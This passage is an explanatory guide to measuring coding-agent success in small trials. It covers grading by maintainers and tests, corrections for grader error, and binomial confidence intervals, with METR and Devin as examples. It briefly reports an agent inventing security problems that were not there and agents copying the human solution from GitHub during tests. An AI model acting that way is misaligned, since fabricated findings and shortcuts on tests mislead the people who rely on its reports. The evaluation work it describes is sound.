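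A small trial can't measure its own ICC reliably. A common method for clustered data is to resample whole clusters and see how much the score changes. When Qiu tried this with tasks from two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Results from earlier systems can provide an estimate instead. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one, although the ICC varied from under 0.01 to about 0.07 between systems. A company that has kept task-by-task results from earlier agents can use them the same way. One without such records should spread its tasks over as many repositories as it can.

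### The people who use the agent

People can form clusters too. If one enthusiast writes all the instructions for 20 tasks, the trial measures how well the agent works for that person. A trial can address this by choosing several of the people who would use the agent in practice, ideally at random, and randomly assigning the tasks to them. In METR's first experiment, every developer could have tasks both with and without AI, so a developer's overall speed did not favour either condition. The effect of AI still differed between people, as about three-quarters of the developers were slower with it and the rest were faster.

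Skill with the tool may explain such differences, but small trials can rarely test this. Only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before, and those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported Cursor experience to more than 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. One or two developers are too few to show how experience affects speed.

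Learning during the trial can also change the result. Becker and colleagues checked for this by leaving out up to the first eight tasks that each developer did with AI, and found a similar slowdown. A 20-task trial is too small for this check. It is better to give everyone a few practice tasks that don't count, and to run the real tasks in random order so that the hard ones don't all come first.

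Specialists who run larger studies report the same difficulties. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of human uplift studies, which measure how much AI changes people's performance, usually in randomised trials. The interviewees' studies had a median of 110 participants, and many concerned biological risks. The interviews provide a useful list of what goes wrong in practice, but they can't show how large each problem is, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

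Several interviewees worried about participants' skill with AI. One expected that complete novices would gain little from a model but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse users' current performance with an AI system with how well they will do after a few years of practice. A trial with beginners measures only current performance. The right participants are also often too expensive to recruit. One study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

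The AI system may also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name was the same, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If the change affects everyone equally, a comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Teams should ask the vendor for a fixed version. If the vendor can't provide one, they can finish the trial within a few days and record the version for every run.

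People in the group without AI may use it anyway, since a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug. METR found AI use in three of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it had banned AI. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, and an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules and researchers can exclude their data. But excluding these participants can bias the comparison if the people who cheat are the ones who were struggling.

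Even when participants follow the rules, the baseline changes over time, because ordinary tools come to include more AI and people get better at using it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR doubts the size of these figures, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. But if the increase is real, a trial that compares a new agent with "how we work now" will have a different baseline each time someone repeats it. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly which tools and ways of working the AI system replaces. For the billing team, that means recording which assistants its developers already use and how long each developer has used the new agent.

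## Judging whether the agent succeeded

The billing team counts a fix as a success if a maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, accepts it without rewriting it. If the team instead counted every fix that passes its automated tests, the same 20 submissions would probably give a higher success rate, and the difference could be larger than the random error. When an agent's true success rate is 50%, the rate observed in a 20-task trial has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about 11 percentage points. When METR compared success rates from automated tests with those from maintainers' verdicts, they differed by 35 points on average, a gap that more tasks would not have narrowed.

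### METR's two code-review studies

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects that had featured in METR's first developer experiment. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue and had written tests for their own solutions. The agent never saw those tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 points).

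METR's staff then read one submission for each of 15 issues and looked for five kinds of problem: wrong or missing core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code. They judged that none of the 15 was ready to be merged into the project without changes.

Comparing 38% with zero exaggerates the gap, because only four of these 15 submissions (27%) had passed the tests. The evidence that the tests are too lenient therefore comes from four submissions. None of the four was mergeable, but that is compatible with a true mergeable share of up to 53% among submissions that pass (a one-sided 95% limit), since an agent with that share would still produce four unmergeable submissions in a row 5% of the time. Even 0 out of 15 has an upper limit of 18%. METR first published a chart with an interval from zero to zero around its result, and later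 corrected it.

Four cases were still enough to show that tests overstate how ready code is to merge. Each of the four submissions had at least three of the five kinds of problem. One, a function for splitting text that contains emoji, worked as well as the human version but was wordier, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and needed better tests, documentation and formatting. Inconsistent reviewing is a poor explanation for the result, because reviewers who wrongly reject a third of good work would reject four good submissions in a row only about 1% of the time. But the trial couldn't establish the size of the gap, since the share of test-passing code that was ready to merge could have been anything from none to about half.

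In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison, using issues from SWE-bench Verified and active maintainers of three of its projects.

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| AI submissions reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Of these, passed the tests | 4 | 265 |
| Reviewers | METR's staff | 4 maintainers |
| Reviewers knew which work was AI's | Yes | No, though they could sometimes guess |
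| Average size of the human solution | Over 500 changed lines | About 17 changed lines |

The agents' success rates were 24 points lower on average when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests (standard error 2.7). This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency; the unadjusted gap is the 35 points given above. After the adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the submissions that passed the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for the project scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either a strict project or a strict reviewer.

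METR notes that its study covers part of one benchmark and one agent scaffold, that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The agents had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their code after comments, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Overlooking them would not have made the four test-passing submissions from 2025 mergeable, because each had at least two other problems.

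The larger study confirmed the direction of the earlier result. Before adjustment, maintainers' merge rates were between a third and a half of the test pass rates, which is within the range consistent with the four submissions. But this result doesn't show how large the gap was in the 2025 study, because changes of 17 lines and 500 lines are very different tasks.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

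METR mixed the AI submissions with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches. They rated the patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over minor issues. METR therefore adjusts each agent's merge rate by dividing it by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

This is a special case of a general formula. Let θ be the true share of acceptable work, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a piece of acceptable work, and *f* the chance that the grader accepts a piece of unacceptable work. The share *p* that the grader accepts will then be, on average:

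*p* = *s* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI models that grade the output of other models. It also works for human graders. Without the correction, the measured success rate can be too high or too low. For example, a grader with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 overrates agents whose true success rate is below 75% and underrates those above it.

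METR divides by 0.68, which is equivalent to setting *f* to zero in the formula and assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. The table shows how the formula adjusts a raw rate of 34% if they sometimes do.

| Chance of accepting bad work (*f*) | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |

Maintainers do accept some bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. These numbers can't be used for *f*, the share of bad work that maintainers accept, because they give the share of accepted work that was bad. But they make zero an optimistic value for *f*. If METR's maintainers also let some bad work through, the agents' true rates are lower than the adjusted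 ones.

The adjusted rates could also be too low. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. The 68% would then be too high and the adjustment too small. The 68% is also an estimate from only 47 patches. If the maintainers accepted 32 of them, the two-sided 95% interval for *s* runs from 53% to 81%, and a raw rate of 34% could become anything from 42% to 64%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

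### Checking the grader in a 20-task trial

The billing team can run the same kind of check on its own maintainers. It picks five old fixes that have worked for months and five bad ones, such as fixes the team later had to undo or good fixes to which a developer has deliberately added a bug. It removes the names, shuffles the ten with the agent's 20 submissions, and gives all 30 to a maintainer who hasn't seen the old fixes before.

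Ten extra reviews are enough to expose a very poor grader, but they can easily miss a milder fault. Someone who accepts only 60% of good work has a 92% chance of rejecting at least one of the five good fixes, while the chance is only 41% for someone who accepts 90%. Even if the grader accepts all five, *s*, the true rate of accepting good work, could be as low as 55% (a one-sided 95% limit). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this by treating a perfect observed score as uncertain.

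Five checks of each kind are far too few to correct the count. Suppose the maintainer accepts 12 of the agent's 20 submissions and, in the checks, four of the five good fixes and one of the five bad ones. The corrected success rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 67%. If the maintainer had accepted the fifth good fix, the rate would be 50%. If the maintainer had instead rejected all five bad ones, it would be 75%. The approximate interval that Lee and colleagues propose, which allows for uncertainty in both the checks and the count, runs from about 3% to 100% here.

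Lee and colleagues start with ten checks of each kind and add more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In one of their examples, an interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 checks, even with an unlimited number of graded tasks. Using a weak grader requires even more checks, because the correction divides by *s* − *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when that difference is small.

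A small team should therefore report the uncorrected count alongside the results of the checks. If the maintainer rejects two or three of the good fixes, the written standard is probably unclear, and the team should rewrite it and have someone else regrade everything.

### Tests, experts and models as graders

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59% of them. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

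METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any work that fails the tests. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where acceptable work had failed. Neither METR's sample nor OpenAI's was random, which may explain why their results differ. OpenAI picked problems that its model kept failing, and faulty tests are most likely to be found among those. If such tests were also common in METR's data, some of the agents' failures were actually successes, and METR's gap is too large.

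OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The auditors disagreed on how many tests were too weak. Weak tests were the problem human engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents where a researcher made the final judgement.

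The gap between test results and expert judgments also depends on what the experts look for. For *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, experts judged only eight of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. They assessed whether a patch closed the security hole, a narrower question than whether a maintainer would want the code. The true number could also be higher than eight, because the experts saw only the patches on which two AI graders had disagreed widely.

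Using an AI model as the grader saves time but introduces errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Suppose a similar grader had an 80% chance of missing each individual failure. In a trial where the agent failed five of 20 tasks, the grader would report no failures 33% of the time.

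With 20 tasks, a team can have an expert read everything. Tests are still worth running first, because they catch faults that a reader may overlook. The expert should also read the work that failed the tests, in case a test is wrong, and check how the agent reached its solution. In several runs of the 2025 study, the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

### Hiding who did the work

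Graders who know that an agent wrote something may hold it to a different standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% reported asking for more evidence before they approve AI-written code. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block AI-written code, compared with 19% for code written by a person.

Experiments that put different labels on the same code have had mixed results. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and found no clear effect of labelling it as human or AI work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed four pieces of code to 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used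 AI to write code themselves. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated identical code higher when the author's job title suggested a senior colleague.

Some of those engineers may have missed the note, and it described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone. Butler and colleagues also cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers did rate AI-assisted engineers as less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. A team can't know in advance how its graders will react, and removing names from 20 submissions takes a few minutes, so the team should hide who produced each submission whenever it can.

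Graders can sometimes tell who wrote a submission even when the name is hidden. METR deleted the debugging files that agents had left behind and told maintainers only that people had written some of the submissions, but it acknowledges that an agent's style could still identify it. Asking graders to guess who wrote each submission after grading it would show how well the blinding worked.

It matters even more when the graders care about the result. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) compared researchers' verdicts on patches from their own automatic repair tools with those of independent annotators. In ten cases, the researchers had called a patch correct and most annotators called it incorrect, while the reverse happened only twice. The Answer.AI testers had no product to defend, but they graded work they had requested and had sometimes spent hours trying to rescue. That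 makes them good judges of whether Devin was useful to them, though a colleague who hadn't spent those hours might have graded a borderline case more leniently.

### Time to repair

A pass-or-fail standard treats code that lacks some documentation the same as code that does nothing useful. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task. Measured by time saved, an agent with no successes in 15 attempts might still have done almost half the work.

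These estimates are rough, because METR's staff didn't make the repairs and were not experts on the projects. The estimates also leave out the time a developer needs to read and understand someone else's code. In METR's first developer experiment, which included the same two projects, developers took longer when they could use AI, so a draft that looks half finished may save no time.

Defects can be tedious to find even when there are only a few. Devin produced a set of documentation files that Husain and colleagues at first thought complete. When they looked more closely, they found that the format was wrong and that Devin had added one package the project didn't use and another that duplicated one it already had. They scored the task as a failure. It might have counted as a success under a standard that allowed 15 minutes of repairs, if someone had found all the faults in that time.

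The billing team could keep its strict standard for the main count and also ask maintainers to time their repairs. A second standard adds information, provided the team chooses the main one beforehand. In the 2026 study, METR also tried counting a submission as a success if a maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to mergeable, which reduced the unadjusted gap from 35 points to 24.

### Help from people

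Kapoor and colleagues let people help an agent past unrelated obstacles, and recommend recording when, why and how anyone steps in. Such help is acceptable when a trial is meant to show only that an agent can do a task. A team estimating how often an agent will succeed in daily use should allow only the help it would provide then. If the agent's software crashes every week and nobody will be there to restart it, the team should count each crash as a failure, even if the agent didn't cause it.

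Suppose an agent completes eight of 20 tasks alone, four more after someone answers a question, and another three after a reviewer points out what is wrong. Its success rate is 40%, 60% or 75%, depending on how much help the rule allows. The billing team's rule allowed one answered question per task, so the team's result is 60%, and it can report the other two figures as extra information. Without a rule fixed in advance, people would be tempted to report whichever figure supported their existing view of the agent.

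Review comments are the hardest kind of help to classify. Human developers routinely get them, so an agent that gets none is at a disadvantage. But a reviewer who points out the faulty line and explains how to fix it has done much of the agent's work. The team should save the exact wording of every answer and comment, and record how many minutes each took to write, so that readers can judge how much of the success to credit to the agent.

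### Inconclusive results

Husain and colleagues classified three quite different results as inconclusive. The first was the Railway deployment, which was impossible. In the second, Devin reviewed a small code base for security problems, found some real ones and made up others. In the third, Devin was supposed to find out why a server login feature wasn't working after a set-up script had run. The script was not the cause, and Devin never suggested looking elsewhere.

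A written standard would have settled at least two of these. An agent given an impossible request should say that it is impossible, so the Railway task was a failure. The login problem was also a failure, because the user wanted the cause and didn't get it. Whether the security review succeeded depends on what the user needed. A list with some false alarms may be good enough for a developer who was going to check every warning anyway, but someone who planned to act on it directly would have wasted time on problems that didn't exist.

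Teams should mark a run "inconclusive" only if it provides no evidence about the agent, for example because the team's own password had expired, and should repeat such runs under a rule written beforehand. A grader who can't decide should ask a second grader instead of leaving the result open. In the Answer.AI trial, the success rate is 15% if the three inconclusive tasks count as failures, 18% if the team drops them and 30% if they count as successes, and the confidence interval changes too.

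## Putting error bars on a success rate from 20 tasks

If the three inconclusive results count as failures, Devin succeeded on 3 of 20 tasks, or 15%. Statisticians have several methods for calculating a 95% interval for that rate. These methods would produce nearly the same interval with thousands of tasks, but they produce noticeably different ones with 20.

| Method | Two-sided 95% interval for 3 of 20 |
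|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | −0.6% to 30.6% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.4% to 36.3% |

All four treat the trial like 20 tosses of a biased coin, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The tasks can differ in difficulty, as long as the team draws them independently and at random from the work it wants to know about. Tasks that come in clusters don't meet this condition. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) warn that treating related tasks as separate coin tosses makes the intervals far too narrow.

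### How the four methods work

The normal approximation is the formula in most textbooks:

*p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 20 tasks, this gives 0.15 ± 0.156. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Twenty results are too few for this approximation when most of them are failures, and the lower limit here falls below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't solve the problem, because the upper limit is also too low. The formula estimates the random error from the observed rate, so an agent with no successes gets an interval from 0% to 0%.

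Wilson's method, published in 1927, considers each possible true rate θ and uses the random error that θ itself would produce. The interval contains every θ for which the observed rate is no more than *z* standard errors away:

|*p* − θ| ≤ *z* × √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*)

Solving this for θ, with *k* as the number of successes, gives:

(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

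For 3 successes in 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is 20.6% ± 15.4 points, or 5.2% to 36.0%. The midpoint is higher than 15% because the method in effect adds about four imaginary tasks, half of them successes, as Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. A simpler version by Agresti and Coull adds exactly two successes and two failures, then applies the textbook formula. This turns 3 of 20 into 5 of 24 and gives 4.6% to 37.1%, which is close enough for a calculation on paper.

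The Clopper-Pearson method calculates its limits directly from binomial probabilities. The lower limit, 3.2%, is the success rate at which an agent would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in 20 tasks. The upper limit, 37.9%, is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. In a spreadsheet, the limits are BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 18) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 17). The method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate if the binomial assumptions hold, but the intervals are usually somewhat wider than necessary.

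The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the success rate before the trial. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining this prior with *k* successes and *n* − *k* failures gives a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, which is Beta(4, 18) for Devin. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

The Bayesian interval is also interpreted differently. It is a credible interval, which means that if the prior is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The other three intervals are confidence intervals, so their 95% is how often intervals calculated the same way would contain the true rate over many repeated trials (only roughly, for Wilson and the normal approximation). The Bayesian posterior distribution can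 also be used to calculate other probabilities, such as the 19% probability that Devin's true success rate on such tasks is above a quarter.

With 20 tasks, the prior can have a large effect. An optimist who started from a Beta(8, 2) prior, which has a mean of 80%, would get Beta(11, 19) and an interval from 20.7% to 54.3%. A team that wants to persuade others should use the uniform prior, or at least say which prior it used.

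### How often the intervals contain the true rate

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate, and a 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%. With 20 tasks, there are only 21 possible success counts, so coverage is easy to calculate exactly by adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate.

Suppose the true success rate is 15%. The normal interval contains it only if the agent succeeds on between two and seven tasks, which happens 82% of the time. With one success, the interval ends at 14.6%, just short of the true rate, and with no successes it has zero width. The intervals from the other three methods include 15% for every count from zero to six, so their coverage is 98%.

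The normal interval's coverage varies with the true rate in no simple pattern. It is 92% if the true rate is 20%, but 89% if the true rate is 25%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behaviour chaotic and found that the usual textbook rules for when the formula is safe are unreliable. For small samples, they recommended either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

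Evaluations of AI models still often use the normal formula. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data with known success rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate.

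The normal intervals contained the true success rate too rarely, especially in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also did badly. It draws thousands of new samples from the trial's own results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their success rates. For 3 successes in 20 tasks, this gives roughly 0% to 30%. If all 20 tasks failed, every new sample would contain only failures, so the bootstrap interval would have zero width, like the normal interval.

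Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size. The test favored the Bayesian method, though, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples but generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation.

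They also computed intervals for a real 20-question test made by the software company LangChain. The model has 26 tools, each of which types one letter, and must use them to spell out strings. For some models the normal interval extended beyond the possible range, and for others it shrank to a single point. For example, a model with 19 correct answers would get a normal interval from 85.4% to 104.6%, while Wilson's method gives 76.4% to 99.1%.

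*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. In newer simulations, Arawjo tested intervals for pass-or-fail results at 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size.

| Method | Average coverage with 15 tasks | Lowest coverage at any rate and sample size |
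|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 17% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 91% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 89% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.7% | 81% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 95% |

The first two averages are so low partly because seven of the 12 rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. An agent that succeeds on 2% of tasks will fail all 20 about two-thirds of the time, and the normal interval then has no width. When Arawjo drew samples of 15 from real benchmark results instead, the normal interval's coverage was 85% and Wilson's was 96%.

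The uniform prior also has a weakness at extreme success rates that the earlier simulations were unlikely to reveal. It pulls the estimate towards 50%, which can push the interval away from a true rate close to zero. This matters little for an agent that completes a fair share of its tasks, but more for one that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

Both papers advise against the normal approximation and the bootstrap for small samples, and Anglin reached the same conclusion in simulations with 10 to 250 observations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a simple success rate, and Bayesian methods for more complicated designs such as clustered questions. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a success rate. The Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, scored slightly better than Wilson on a combined measure of width and coverage, but the evalstats package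 uses non-Bayesian methods where it can, for consistency. The package does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

For a 20-task trial, Wilson's interval is a good default, and Clopper-Pearson suits a team that wants guaranteed coverage. Choosing one over the other moves each end of Devin's interval by only about two percentage points, and how the team counts unclear results can matter much more.

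### Inconclusive results and early successes

The next table applies the Clopper-Pearson method to four ways of counting the Answer.AI results.

| How to count | Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive results are failures | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| Leave out inconclusive results | 3 of 17 | 18% | 3.8% to 43.4% |
| Inconclusive results are successes | 6 of 20 | 30% | 11.9% to 54.3% |
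| Leave out the two early successes; inconclusive results are failures | 1 of 18 | 6% | 0.1% to 27.3% |

Leaving out the inconclusive results means either assuming that Devin would have succeeded on those tasks about as often as on the others, or limiting the claim to tasks with a clear outcome. Agents may well do worse on tasks that are hard to judge, which would make that assumption wrong.

A safer approach is to report the widest range that the unclear results allow. If nobody can tell how many of the three unclear results were successes, the true count is somewhere between three and six. Taking the lower limit for 3 of 20 and the upper limit for 6 of 20 gives a range of 3.2% to 54.3%. Whatever the right verdicts are, this range contains the true success rate at least 95% of the time, if the other assumptions hold. However, it is about 16 percentage points wider than the interval for 3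 of 20.

Grading against a written standard narrows the range again. Under that standard, the Railway deployment and the login problem were failures, which leaves only the security review in doubt. The success count is then three or four of 20, and the range is 3.2% to 43.7%, which is more than ten percentage points narrower with no extra runs.

The two early successes were real, but they prompted the larger trial, so a fair count leaves them out. Without them, Devin succeeded on 1 of 18 tasks, or 2 of 18 if the security review counts as a success. The error bars across both counts run from 0.1% to 34.7%. This range is the fairest summary of the trial's random error, and it includes the 15% that news sites reported as well as success rates below 1%.

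### How the interval shrinks with more tasks

The interval narrows slowly as the trial gets larger. The table shows Wilson intervals for agents that succeed on exactly 20% or 50% of their tasks.

| Tasks | Interval if 20% succeed | Width in points | Interval if 50% succeed | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% to 51.0% | 45.3 | 23.7% to 76.3% | 52.7 |
| 20 | 8.1% to 41.6% | 33.5 | 29.9% to 70.1% | 40.1 |
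| 50 | 11.2% to 33.0% | 21.8 | 36.6% to 63.4% | 26.7 |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 15.5 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 19.2 |
| 400 | 16.4% to 24.2% | 7.8 | 45.1% to 54.9% | 9.8 |

The width of the error bars is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. This is because chance results partly cancel out. The variance of the number of successes grows in proportion to *n*, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the expected number, grows in proportion to √*n*. Dividing the number of successes by *n* to get a rate also divides this error by *n*, which makes it proportional to 1/√*n*.

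When exactly half the tasks succeed, the width of Wilson's interval simplifies to *z*/√(*n* + *z*²). Narrowing it to ten points (plus or minus five) takes about 380 tasks. Early tasks narrow the interval most. Going from 10 to 20 tasks narrows it by almost 13 points, while going from 100 to 110 narrows it by less than one. Running the same 20 tasks five times does not count as running 100 tasks, because the extra runs provide no information about other tasks.

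Intervals are widest when about half the tasks succeed, since *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. A team that doesn't know what success rate to expect can plan with the 50% columns, which won't understate the width.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The intervals in this section don't account for selection effects or grader error. The formulas use only the number of successes and the number of tasks, so 12 successes in 20 tasks gets the same interval whether the team drew the tasks at random or the vendor picked them.

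Suppose a team grades an agent with automated tests, and 12 of its 20 submissions pass. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 38.7% to 78.1%. In METR's larger code-review study, success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, after adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. If the same gap applied here, the success rate by the maintainers' standard would be about 36%, just below the interval. With 120 passes in 200 tasks, the interval would narrow to 53% to 67%, and 36% would be far below it.

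Some methods can account for grader error if the team measures it. When a model does the grading, the evalstats package can compare its scores with human verdicts on a random subset of the items, then correct the success rate and adjust the interval. But it needs at least 50 items, with people grading at least 15 of them, so it can't be used for a 20-task trial.

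## Testing a benchmark score against a field trial

People often use a trial's success rate to check the score a vendor advertises. For Devin, the two numbers are nearly the same. Devin succeeded on 15% of Answer.AI's tasks, counting inconclusive ones as failures, and Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives a score of 13.86%, or 79 of 570 issues. Cognition drew those 570 at random from the benchmark's 2,294 issues to save time. The 95% Wilson interval for its score is 11.3% to 16.9%.

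### What the Devin trial refuted

Devin completed three of the 20 tasks, and an agent with a success rate of 13.86% would complete 2.8 on average. No result from 20 tasks could have shown that the score was too high at the usual 5% cut-off, because an agent with that success rate would fail all 20 tasks 5.1% of the time. Many people nevertheless read the trial as a refutation of Cognition's claims. Tangermann, for example, called Devin "astonishingly bad at its job."

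The trial is evidence against much higher rates, however. If Devin's true success rate on such tasks were 34.4%, it would have a 5% chance of three or fewer successes, so a one-sided 5% test rejects any rate above about 34%. That limit depends on which tasks are included and which results count as successes. Without the two early successes, it falls to 24%, or to 31% if the security review counts as a success. With all 20 tasks included and all three inconclusive results counted as successes, it rises to 51%.

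Cognition's demonstrations had given a more favourable impression. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) showed Devin building and deploying a website, fixing bugs, fine-tuning an AI model and doing a job from Upwork. Each demonstration supports the claim that Devin could do that task, which failures on other tasks can't refute. But viewers might easily have concluded that Devin would complete at least half of such jobs. An agent with a 50% success rate would complete three or fewer out of 20 only about 0.1% of the time, so the trial is strong evidence against a success rate that high. The announcement also included the 13.86% score, which means Devin had failed on about six in seven of the benchmark issues.

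The near match between 15% and 13.86% doesn't confirm the score either, because the two numbers measure different things. On the benchmark, Devin had up to 45 minutes for each issue, with no help from users, and unit tests decided whether it succeeded. In Answer.AI's trial, Devin also did research and started new projects, and the people who helped it also judged the results. Only five of the 20 tasks were changes to existing projects, the kind of work SWE-bench tests. Devin failed all five, but an agent with a 13.86% success rate would do so 47% of the time.

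### Testing a claimed success rate

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent fixes 70% of bugs, and the billing team wants to know whether the rate on its own bugs is lower. An exact binomial test takes three steps:

1. Before the trial, the team writes down the claimed rate, the number of tasks and the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting a true claim, here 5%.
2. It finds the largest number of successes *c* for which an agent that met the claim would have at most a 5% chance of *c* or fewer.
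3. It runs all 20 tasks and rejects the claim if the agent has *c* or fewer successes.

With *n* tasks and a claimed rate *p*₀, the probability in the second step is:

P(*X* ≤ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*₀ᵏ × (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* tasks succeed. In a spreadsheet, BINOM.DIST(10, 20, 0.7, TRUE) gives 4.8%, and changing the 10 to 11 gives 11.3%. The team therefore rejects the 70% claim if the agent completes ten tasks or fewer.

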